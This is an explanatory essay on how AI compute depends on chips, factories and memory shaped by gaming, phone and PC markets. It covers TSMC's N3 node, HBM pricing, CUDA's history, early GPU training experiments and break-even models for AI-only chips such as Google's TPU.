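# How far AI progress depends on chips whose supply is set by non-AI markets

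## What does it mean for AI to depend on chips made for other markets?

AI models run on computer chips, and nearly every stage of making those chips either also serves other customers or was first developed to serve them. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once, began as a part for drawing images in video games. Orders for phone and personal computer chips filled the most advanced factories before AI orders did. The companies that make memory for AI processors also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. The buyers of chips for these other products make up non-AI markets, meaning that their demand does not come from training or running AI models.

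An AI chip is a processor designed or sold mainly to train and run such models. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts total shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million by late 2025. The supply matters because developers get much of their compute, the amount of calculation available to them, by adding chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute, better chips for about 27 per cent, and longer training runs for the rest.

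### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Rubin, the generation of data-centre GPU that follows Blackwell, goes through the usual steps, starting with design. Engineers set the requirements, work out the circuit's logic and use specialised software to turn it into a physical layout. They draw the layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, following the factory's rules. Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie.

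Much of this effort also goes into other products. In the annual report it filed in February 2026, Nvidia describes a single architecture for data centres, games, professional graphics and cars, which lets it spread its research spending over all four. For instance, it used Blackwell in both game cards and data-centre systems. The products also share CUDA, the software platform that programmers use on every Nvidia GPU.

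Nvidia then sends the layout to TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others). The layout becomes a set of photomasks, which work like stencils. TSMC coats a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask and etches away the exposed pattern. It repeats this cycle with new masks and materials over hundreds of steps. All the chips on a wafer go through these steps together, so the industry counts factory output in wafers.

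Rubin uses a version of TSMC's N3 node. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the processors in recent iPhones and Macs, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's high-end phone chips, and some of Intel's PC processors do too. Phone and AI processors need different masks, but TSMC makes them in the same buildings with mostly the same machines, so each wafer it starts for one customer takes up capacity it could have used for another.

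The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. The ordinary working memory in computers and phones is DRAM. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and hardly anyone outside AI buys it. But HBM shares these companies' wafer capacity with ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. A gigabyte of HBM therefore displaces about three gigabytes of DRAM that could have gone into phones or PCs.

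Advanced packaging, the next step, joins processor and memory in one unit and is the least shared of the manufacturing steps. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Phones use InFO, which puts the memory on top of the processor to save thickness. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026) find in *Apple-TSMC* that Apple and Nvidia do not currently compete for the same packaging lines, though they expect some overlap as Apple adopts more complex packages for its largest computer chips.

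The finished unit goes onto a circuit board, then into a server and a rack. At this stage AI buyers again need products that other markets also use. A data centre needs general-purpose processors, network switches, storage, cooling and power equipment, and large amounts of ordinary DRAM. In Nvidia's Rubin racks, each general-purpose processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of this DRAM, three times as much as in the previous design. Those processors and some of the switches are also N3 chips, so they draw on the same wafer supply as the GPU.

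AI's share of demand varies widely between the steps of chip production, so no single figure describes it well. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor wafers.

### Four kinds of dependence

AI can depend on other markets in four ways, and they do not rise and fall together.

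One kind of dependence is on chip designs made for other markets. AI developers who use GPUs benefit from engineering and software that gamers and other customers helped finance. A company can end this dependence by designing a chip only for AI, as Google did with the TPU, but then AI work has to cover the whole design cost.

AI also depends on manufacturing technology that others paid for. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new node, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Somebody has to buy the early output, when many chips on each wafer are faulty and costs are high. For about a decade, that buyer was mostly Apple. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple took more than half of each new node at launch from the 20-nanometre generation of 2014 onwards,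 and in some cases nearly all of it. N3 followed this pattern. Its first version, which went on sale in 2023, was expensive and had production problems. Phone and PC makers were N3's main customers until most AI chip families moved to it in 2026.

This dependence is unusual because other markets can't withdraw their help once they have given it. If every phone maker stopped buying tomorrow, TSMC would still know how to make N3 chips. AI is exposed at the next node, which needs its own early buyers. These may not be phone makers, since Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16, a coming TSMC node designed for data-centre chips.

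AI now depends on factory capacity shared with other markets. Where phones and AI chips use the same node, AI buyers can get more wafers without waiting for a new factory, provided that other customers get fewer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) uses this to explain why processor wafers limited AI chip production less than HBM or packaging did in 2024 and 2025. AI chip designers could outbid other customers for wafers, but they already used most of the existing packaging capacity. In principle, sharing factories also means that a surge in demand for phones could leave fewer wafers for AI chips.

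Finally, AI depends on prices set in other markets. HBM is the clearest case. Almost all of it goes to AI, but its makers could use the same wafers for ordinary DRAM, and they compare the profits. By March 2026, the profit margin on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed the margin in existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI buyers who want additional HBM will probably have to pay more than those contracts specify. The price of HBM thus follows the price of ordinary DRAM, which nearly every electronics maker wants. AI also helps push up the price of ordinary DRAM, because AI servers use a growing amount of it.

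A chip can be free of one of these ties and still have the others. Google designed the seventh-generation TPU only for AI, but TSMC makes it on N3, a node that matured on orders for phone and PC chips and is still used for them, and its HBM comes from suppliers who could sell ordinary DRAM instead. Spending more on AI-only designs therefore doesn't increase the supply of wafers. Conversely, if AI orders filled all of N3, Nvidia's GPUs would no longer share a node with phones, but their architecture would still come from gaming hardware and still be used in it.

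### Who covers the fixed cost, and who sets the price

Developing a node and equipping its factories are very large fixed costs, which do not grow with the number of chips made. TSMC spent about NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, or 6.5 per cent of its revenue, and its capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. TSMC says in its annual report that serving a range of end markets smooths out swings in demand, which keeps its factories full and brings in money for later investment.

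An invented example shows what other buyers contribute. Suppose a node has a fixed cost of $10 billion and can produce 1 million wafers over its life, and each wafer costs a further $5,000 in materials, energy and labour. If the buyers share the fixed cost equally per wafer, then

cost per wafer = $5,000 + ($10 billion ÷ number of wafers sold).

That comes to $15,000 if all 1 million wafers are sold. The last column of the table shows what happens if phone makers cancel all their orders and AI buyers keep buying as many wafers as before.

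| AI buyers' share of output | Wafers they buy | Fixed cost they cover | Cost per AI wafer, node full | Cost per AI wafer, phone orders gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | $0.5 billion | $15,000 | $205,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | $5 billion | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | $9 billion | $15,000 | about $16,100 |

As long as the node is full, AI's share of its output doesn't affect the cost of an AI wafer, but it greatly affects how much AI buyers would lose if phone makers left. At a 5 per cent share, AI buyers pay half a billion dollars for the use of a $10 billion technology, and the node would be uneconomic for them without phone makers. At 90 per cent, losing the phone makers would add about 7 per cent to the cost of a wafer. N3 has moved a long way down this table. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of its output in 2026.

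The hypothetical node is small. One million wafers is less than six months of N3 production at 180,000 wafers a month, the rate reported in *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026), a news item from the market research firm TrendForce. The example also leaves out three things that matter in practice.

The effect of losing phone orders depends partly on timing. If the orders disappear before TSMC builds the factory, AI buyers must accept the higher cost or go without the node. If they disappear afterwards, TSMC has already spent the $10 billion and gains from selling a wafer at any price above $5,000. TSMC then bears the loss at first, but AI buyers are affected later if it leaves less money for the next node.

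AI buyers might also take over the wafers that phone makers give up. If they already bought half the output, they would need to double their orders to bring the cost back to $15,000, and they would get twice as many chips. If they bought only 5 per cent, they would need to buy twenty times as much. Losing phone orders would therefore seriously harm a small AI industry but could help a large one that is short of wafers.

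Memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so wafers made up at most about a third. A rise in the wafer price from $15,000 to $25,000 would therefore add less than a quarter to the total component cost.

When a factory is full, the price depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out if wafers cost slightly more, rather than on who covers the fixed cost. Suppose AI buyers want half the output of the invented node and would pay up to $40,000 a wafer. Phone makers want more than the other half, and their bids start at $25,000 for the most expensive handsets and fall from there. The foundry fills the highest bids first until it runs out of wafers, and the last phone maker to get any will pay at most $18,000. If all customers pay the same price, it settles at about $18,000, far below what the AI buyers would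 have paid.

If AI demand grows to 90 per cent of the node's output, only the phone makers willing to pay the most remain, and the lowest bidder among them will pay, say, $23,000. That bidder still sets the price, even though AI buyers now cover nine-tenths of the fixed cost. Once AI demand exceeds the node's entire output, AI buyers have only each other to outbid, and the price can climb towards $40,000. Until then, the remaining customers who can afford less hold the price down for AI buyers.

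The two roles have real counterparts at TSMC, though they are less tidy. Kundojjala and colleagues describe Apple as an anchor customer whose predictable demand justifies the fixed cost of new factories, and whose orders TSMC knew three years ahead. Nvidia, in their account, adds high-margin growth. TSMC also does not simply sell to the highest bidder. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relays a press report of N3 price rises of up to 15 per cent in the second half of 2026, driven by AI demand, which is modest for a node with far more demand than supply. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers could not survive it, and that the company was working with them to allocate the wafers. Some buyers willing to pay the going price therefore get fewer wafers than they ask for, and allocation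 depends on their standing with TSMC as well as on what they will pay.

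## How did AI come to run on chips built for video games?

Modern AI is based on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large tables of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means running examples through it and correcting the weights slightly after each example or batch. Between about 2005 and 2013, researchers found that graphics cards sold for gaming could do this work faster and more cheaply than the processors they had been using. Meanwhile, Nvidia had spent heavily on making its cards programmable and relied on sales to gamers to distribute them.

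### Why drawing images and training networks need the same arithmetic

A game stores each object as a mesh of points in three-dimensional space. To draw a frame, the computer multiplies the coordinates of every point by a matrix, a small table of numbers that represents the camera's position and angle. It then works out a colour for each pixel. A frame needs millions of these simple calculations, and few depend on the result of another.

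A neural network does something similar on a larger scale. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. In symbols, the layer computes

y = f(Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W is the matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and f is the function. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and no unit has to wait for another. Researchers usually put many examples through at once, so the work becomes the multiplication of one large matrix by another. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications but uses only 2n² input numbers. The chip can therefore use each number n times, which makes it easier to keep its arithmetic units busy.

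The central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer, uses much of its area for fast local memory and for circuits that help it finish a single varied sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has many more arithmetic units, each of them simpler. The GeForce GTX 280, a game card that Nvidia released in June 2008, can work on 240 numbers at once, compared with 16 for Intel's Core i7-960, a four-core CPU of the same period. The GTX 280 can also read 141 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 32 for the CPU.

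Games also tolerate short delays, as *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) explains. A single pixel can wait as long as the whole frame appears on time, so a GPU waiting for data on one pixel switches to another. Training also tolerates short delays, because researchers care how long a batch takes, not how long each multiplication takes.

Training still had to be adapted to the GPU. Raina, Madhavan and Ng point out in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that each correction to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so programmers could not simply give every processor its own share of the examples and combine the answers at the end. They had to split up the arithmetic inside each correction, which is practical on a GPU because its units share memory and can coordinate quickly. Moving data between main memory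 and the card was slow, so Raina and colleagues kept all the weights on the card and sent the examples over in large blocks.

### How Nvidia opened its game cards to other work

Early graphics chips could only carry out a fixed series of drawing steps. In 2001 Nvidia introduced a chip that let game developers write short programs to colour each pixel. Nvidia later added standard 32-bit arithmetic, which made it easier to move scientific calculations from CPUs. According to *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* (Peddie, 2025), laboratories began running scientific calculations through these pixel programs in about 2004.

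Using GPUs for calculations other than graphics was awkward at first, because the programmer had to rewrite the calculation as drawing operations. Researchers managed it for small neural networks in 2005, with modest gains in speed. CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006 and first released in 2007, removed this step. With CUDA, the programmer writes code for one small piece of the work, such as computing a single entry of a matrix, in a language close to C. The GPU then runs thousands of copies of that code on different data.

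Nvidia put CUDA on its GeForce game cards, including those whose owners would never use it, rather than only on expensive cards for scientists. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* that it did so because developers write software for computers that many people already own, and Nvidia was selling millions of GeForce cards a year. Many researchers played games and built their own PCs, and university labs built small clusters from the same parts, so they came across CUDA on hardware they already had. Nvidia also promoted CUDA directly. In one of its *2009 Press Releases* (2009), it named the University of Tennessee a CUDA Center of Excellence, partly for teaching it.

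Huang recalls that CUDA raised the cost of making a card by 50 per cent when Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 35 per cent. On those figures, the cost of making a card that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, leaving $2.50. Gamers would not pay more for a feature they did not use. Huang says that Nvidia's market value fell from roughly $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and that the investment took a decade to pay off. In his 2026 conference keynote, he said that CUDA had consumed "the vast majority of our company's profits", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

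Huang was speaking from memory nearly twenty years later, and the accounts from the time suggest that CUDA was only part of the trouble. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended May 2, 2010* (2010) gives a gross profit of $189.7 million on revenue of $664.2 million for the quarter to April 2009, a margin of about 29 per cent. A year later the margin was about 46 per cent. Nvidia also reported one-off costs from warranty claims and a royalty dispute in its results for the financial year that ended in January 2009. By the last quarter of the 2011 financial year its margin was a record 48.1 per cent, according to Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review* (2011). None of these figures shows the cost of CUDA separately.

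Gamers paid for the design of the GPU and for the production volume that made it cheap. Nvidia's shareholders bore the extra cost of CUDA, earning less on each card for years. But without game sales, Nvidia would have had no profit to give up, and there would have been no large group of people who already owned the hardware.

### What the early experiments measured

Raina and colleagues at Stanford compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a 3.16-gigahertz dual-core CPU by training single-layer networks to find patterns in small patches of natural photographs. The CPU ran the faster of two highly optimised matrix libraries. With the smallest network, the CPU took 497 seconds to train on a million examples and the GPU took 38.6 seconds, which made the GPU 12.9 times as fast. With the largest, which had 45 million weights, the CPU took almost 35 hours and the GPU took 29 minutes, which made the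 GPU 72.6 times as fast.

Much of that increase came from the CPU slowing down on larger networks. The largest network had about 11 times as many weights as the second-smallest. The GPU took 9 times as long on it, roughly in proportion, but the CPU took 42 times as long. Other methods gained less from the GPU. It was about 10 times as fast as the CPU for networks made up of many small matrices, and 5 to 15 times as fast for sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few basic patterns.

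The next experiment, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether more computation could replace cleverer methods. They trained plain networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits on which researchers had been trying increasingly complicated techniques. The training used backpropagation, a decades-old procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. To keep the networks from memorising the 60,000 training images, the team distorted the images slightly before each pass.

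A GTX 280 ran the training routines 40 times as fast as the CPU in the same computer. The best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours. At the CPU's speed, the same run would have taken about 190 days. The network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 per cent. The previous record was 0.39 per cent and had required a more complex method. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group reported a GPU speedup of more than 50-fold.

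AlexNet brought the approach to a much wider audience in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained this network on two Nvidia game cards in a single computer and entered it in ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. The best entry of 2011 had mislabelled 25.8 per cent of the images. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent, and that every winner since had used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, on GPUs. The contest measured accuracy, not speed. The 35-fold speed-up the paper gives for AlexNet comes from later tests by Nvidia.

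In 2012, Google researchers had instead used 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines to train a network with more than a billion weights, which learned to detect faces and other objects from unlabelled images. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reproduced this kind of result with three machines, each holding four GeForce GTX 680 cards. One of the researchers worked at Nvidia and the rest at Stanford. Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best unit for detecting faces was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for guessing.

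The game cards also needed fast connections between machines. Copying one card's weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds, while the card needed only milliseconds of calculation for each image. Coates and colleagues therefore linked the machines with InfiniBand, a fast network used in supercomputers. They also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 machines in about three days. It was slightly worse at detecting faces than the smaller network, so the extra computation brought no gain without better methods.

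### The Hardware Lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks.

Hooker calls the period before GPUs the "lost decades". Researchers had invented backpropagation by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they applied it to convolutional networks, the type AlexNet later used. Some researchers had already argued in the early 1980s that such networks would need massively parallel computers. Most of the field nevertheless ignored neural networks for another two decades. CPUs were poor at multiplying large matrices, and the programming languages AI researchers favoured, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logical rules.

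The Connection Machine, a parallel computer built in 1985, suited logic programs better than neural networks, and its maker went bankrupt after its military funding ended. Chips made specifically for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but each new version cost too much. Hooker argues that without a consumer market, these chips had too few users to be viable. She puts the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million. If 1,000 research labs split a $30 million cost, each would pay $30,000, while spreading it over 10 million game cards would add $3 to the cost of each card.

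One objection is that neural networks would have won without game chips, only later. The MNIST result supports this, because Cireşan and colleagues beat newer and more complicated methods by giving an old algorithm far more computation. That suggests neural networks were already a good idea and lacked only the hardware. Hooker herself acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

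Researchers can also influence which hardware exists. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, advises them to write software for new kinds of chips before these are widely available, because this creates a market for the chips. CUDA's origins partly fit that pattern. Huang recalls that scientists working on other parallel processors noticed Nvidia's GPUs once they had standard arithmetic, and that their interest led Nvidia to develop the programming tools that became CUDA. But the scientists did not have to fund the chip, because gamers were already buying it.

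The same process can hold back new ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and other chips optimised for large matrix multiplications. Most current language models use a type of network called a transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates text by gradually refining a noisy draft.

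### How long would AI have waited without game chips?

A rough estimate of the delay compares the GPU's lead with the pace at which CPUs were improving. Suppose a GPU is S times as fast as a CPU, and CPUs improve by a fraction g each year. After t years CPUs are (1 + g)ᵗ times as fast as before, and they match the original GPU when this equals S. So

delay = ln(S) ÷ ln(1 + g).

Thompson and Spanuth report that CPU performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004, but by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008. CPUs would have needed about 9 years to match Nvidia's 35-fold speed-up at the faster rate, and about 37 years at 10 per cent a year. The experiments took place between 2009 and 2013, so the slower rate applies, and the delay would have been at least 37 years.

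That result depends heavily on the speed-up, and Lee and colleagues, who worked at Intel, found a much smaller one. They ran 14 kinds of calculation on a GTX 280 GPU and a Core i7-960 CPU, with code optimised for both. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times as fast at convolution (sliding a small filter across an image), the two tasks closest to neural networks. They attributed the larger figures in earlier studies to unoptimised CPU code and comparisons between fast GPUs and slow CPUs.

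| Speed-up | Where it comes from | Delay at 48% a year | Delay at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Intel, average of 14 tasks | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3.9 | Intel, matrix multiplication | 3 years | 14 years |
| 10 | Stanford, networks of small matrices | 6 years | 24 years |
| 35 | Nvidia, AlexNet | 9 years | 37 years |
| 73 | Stanford, largest network | 11 years | 45 years |

Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in this result. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, complained that the study compared a recent CPU with a GPU that was two years old and two generations behind. This is a fair objection to using the study to judge the GPUs of 2010, but it matters less here because Raina and Cireşan had used the same card. Lee and colleagues left out the time needed to move data onto the card, and this omission favoured the GPU.

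A plausible explanation for the gap between 3.9 and 40 is that the higher figure compares the GPU with plain code on one CPU core. Cireşan and colleagues dismissed vector instructions, which could make the CPU up to four times as fast, as insufficient, and dividing the work among its four cores as difficult. If they used neither method, as this suggests, perfect use of both would have cut the GPU's lead from 40 to 2.5. Real programs rarely come close to perfect use, so the true lead over good CPU code was probably somewhat higher. For networks like these, 3 to 10 seems more realistic than 35.

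The formula also assumes that researchers would have kept using one CPU at a time, but they could have bought more. If m CPUs work together at efficiency e, where 1 means no time lost to coordination, the remaining gap is S ÷ (m × e). Eight CPUs at half efficiency would close a 3.9-fold gap immediately. Ten CPUs at half efficiency would reduce a 35-fold gap to 7-fold and cut the delay at 10 per cent a year from 37 years to 20.

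Google's 16,000-core project shows that the company could have continued with neural networks even if nobody had made game cards. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee wrote in 2012 that the project had moved well past earlier results just by using more computation. University groups were in a harder position. Coates and colleagues thought a system of this size was beyond the means of most researchers, and dividing one network among many machines took specialised engineering. The groups behind the other early GPU results all worked at universities or similar institutes, and each needed only a card or two.

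A delay of 37 years therefore looks far too long for the breakthroughs of 2009 to 2012. At Google, the delay might have been close to zero. For university labs, which could have afforded small clusters but not large ones, a delay of several years seems likely, and ten or more is possible if they had stayed with single processors. These estimates consider only computing speed. Fewer people would also have been experimenting in the meantime, and the formula leaves out any improvements to algorithms that would have been missed as a result.

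Later milestones would probably have been delayed more, because the GPU's lead kept growing. In 2008 the GTX 280 could read from memory about 4 times as fast as a good CPU. In a 2018 comparison by Thompson and Spanuth, Nvidia's P100 could read from memory almost 10 times as fast as an Intel server chip. But the P100 was a data-centre GPU, not a game card, so by then buyers outside gaming were helping to pay for the lead.

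## When does it pay to design chips for AI alone?

Gaming graphics cards gave AI researchers cheap hardware, but a GPU also contains circuits for drawing images, which neural networks don't use. A company that designs a chip only for AI can fill that space with more arithmetic units, but it must recover the design cost before ordinary chips catch up. Thompson and Spanuth expressed this trade-off as a formula in the 2018 working paper that documented the slowdown in CPU progress. A journal version followed in 2021.

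### A formula for the break-even point

The model compares two ways of spending the same money. The buyer can get one specialised chip, which is much faster at the start but never improves, or a series of general chips (in practice CPUs), replacing each one after m years with a newer model. T is the number of years the buyer could keep this up for the price of the specialised chip. If the specialised chip starts out S times as fast, and general chips improve by a fraction g each year, the specialised chip does more work over the T years when

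S ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT), where r = ln(1 + g).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general chips over the period, divided by the speed of the first one. Over ten years, chips that improve by 8 per cent a year average about 1.5 times their starting speed. At 48 per cent a year they average 12.6 times, so an AI-only chip that started out ten times as fast would still fall short.

T depends on the price of the specialised chip, and so on how many buyers share its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either chip costs k dollars to make, that each general chip also carries k dollars of fixed cost, and that both sellers add the same markup. If N specialised chips share a fixed cost F, then

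T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (k × N)).

When N is small, each specialised chip is expensive, and the same money would pay for many years of improving general chips. Combining the two formulas gives the smallest N at which specialised chips are worth their cost.

Thompson and Spanuth take m as 4 years and k as $50, based on Intel's costs and sales. They put the fixed cost of a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million with the most advanced manufacturing technology and $30 million with an older one. If general chips improve by 8 per cent a year, as they did from 2008 to 2013, an $80 million chip that is ten times as fast breaks even at about 71,000 units. Each unit then costs about $1,170, including its share of the fixed cost, compared with $100 for a general chip. If general chips improve by 48 per cent a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, the specialised chip breaks even at about 440,000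 units.

The first three columns of numbers in the table use the 2018 costs. Companies rarely publish what a current design costs, so the last two use invented figures of $500 million to design an AI chip and $5,000 to make each one. The percentages show how fast general chips improve each year.

| Speed-up | $30 million, 48% | $30 million, 8% | $80 million, 8% | $500 million, 48% | $500 million, 8% |
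|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 220,000 | 166,000 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 167,000 | 27,000 | 71,000 | 28,000 | 4,400 |
| 100 | 83,000 | 15,000 | 39,000 | 14,000 | 2,400 |

The hypothetical chip costs six times as much to design as the $80 million one but breaks even on a sixteenth as many units, because each chip costs a hundred times as much to make. The break-even number is proportional to the design cost divided by the cost of making each chip (F ÷ k).

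One oddity of the model is how long the buyer has to keep the chip. In the 71,000-unit case T is 47 years. A data centre would be more likely to spend the money on many general chips at once and replace everything after four years. The specialised chip then pays if its speed-up is at least as large as its price ratio, which gives

N = F ÷ (k × (2S − 1)).

For the $80 million chip with a tenfold speed-up, N is about 84,000, close to the original answer. For the hypothetical current chip, a twofold speed-up pays from about 33,000 units. A chip with no speed advantage still breaks even at 100,000 units, because the buyer no longer contributes to another company's fixed costs. That number is modest compared with the roughly 20 million AI chips the industry had shipped by late 2025. A company that designs chips for its own use also avoids paying the seller's profit, which lowers the threshold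 further.

Software adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting code for a new chip costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office. The same cost discourages users from going back once they have switched.

### Google's first TPU

Google had considered special chips for its data centres since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could have used them ran almost free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would force it to double its data centres. The Register's *Revealed* (2017) put the extra spending at perhaps $15 billion, assuming 15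 major sites at about $1 billion each.

Google wanted to quickly build a chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The team designed, tested and installed the TPU in 15 months, while still hiring some of the engineers. It saved time by limiting the chip to inference, which means running a trained network. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training. The team also used a 28-nanometre process, when Intel's server CPUs were already on 22 nanometres.

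The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The weights sit in the grid and the inputs flow across it, with each unit passing its results directly to the next. The chip therefore reads a number from memory once and uses it many times. Sato and Young (2017) calculate in *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* that 65,536 units working 700 million times a second perform 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, or 92 trillion operations if each multiplication and addition is counted separately.

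So many units fit on the chip because they use 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying two of these takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers. The TPU also leaves out most of the circuitry that lets a CPU handle varied programs, so control circuits take up 2 per cent of its area.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel CPU and Nvidia's K80, a data-centre GPU, on six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's inference work. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The K80 was only slightly faster than the CPU. Voice search users are bothered by delays that wouldn't matter in training. One of the six networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which left little time to gather the large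 batches that keep a GPU busy.

Nvidia objected that Google had compared its TPU with an outdated GPU. Google's engineers answered in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2018) that the K80 was the right comparison for a chip installed in 2015. The K80 used the same 28-nanometre process as the TPU, and newer GPUs lacked the memory error checks that Google required. Cloud companies also took a long time to install new GPUs. The K80, for example, reached Amazon's cloud 22 months after it was announced. This is a good defence of Google's 2013 decision, but it gives little indication of how a TPU would have compared with the GPUs of 2017.

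The TPU easily meets the model's condition. If designing it cost $30 million, which is Thompson and Spanuth's figure for an older process, a 15-fold speed-up would have paid for the design at 20,000 to 25,000 chips under any version of the formula. Outside experts put the actual cost in the tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $1 billion Google would have saved by avoiding a single data centre. Moving the software also took little work, since the six networks needed only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each, although Google had to write a compiler to translate them.

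The design still relied on parts from other markets. The TPU stored its weights in DDR3, the ordinary DRAM of the time, and memory speed limited its performance on four of the six networks. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that GDDR5, the graphics memory used on the K80, would have roughly tripled the speed the TPU achieved in practice.

### What Nvidia's game and data-centre chips still share

Nvidia added AI circuits to its GPUs instead of designing a separate AI chip. Its V100, a data-centre GPU announced in May 2017, contained Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. The trade publication The Next Platform noted that this let Nvidia sell one platform for both scientific simulation and deep learning. Sales to AI buyers had to cover only the cost of the extra design work and chip area, because other customers helped pay for the rest. Amazon offered the V100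 in its cloud within five months of the announcement.

Tensor Cores also made it harder for a rival AI chip to pay off. Thompson and Spanuth cite an Nvidia figure that the V100 ran inference 30 times as fast as a CPU. That matches the top of the range Google had measured for its TPU, although the tests were different. A designer starting in 2018 therefore had to beat a GPU that already had much of the benefit of specialisation, and was unlikely to achieve a speed-up of 10 or more over the best available chip. A large buyer's case for designing its own chip came to depend more on the number of chips it needed and on avoiding Nvidia's prices.

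Nvidia's game cards now also have Tensor Cores, and they share CUDA cores, the basic arithmetic units, with the data-centre line. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) lists 21,760 CUDA cores in the GeForce RTX 5090, a game card, and 28,672 in Rubin, only about a third more. Nvidia's data-centre and graphics products also share software. An update to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations, works on both its GB200 data-centre systems and the RTX PRO 6000, a professional graphics card of the same generation.

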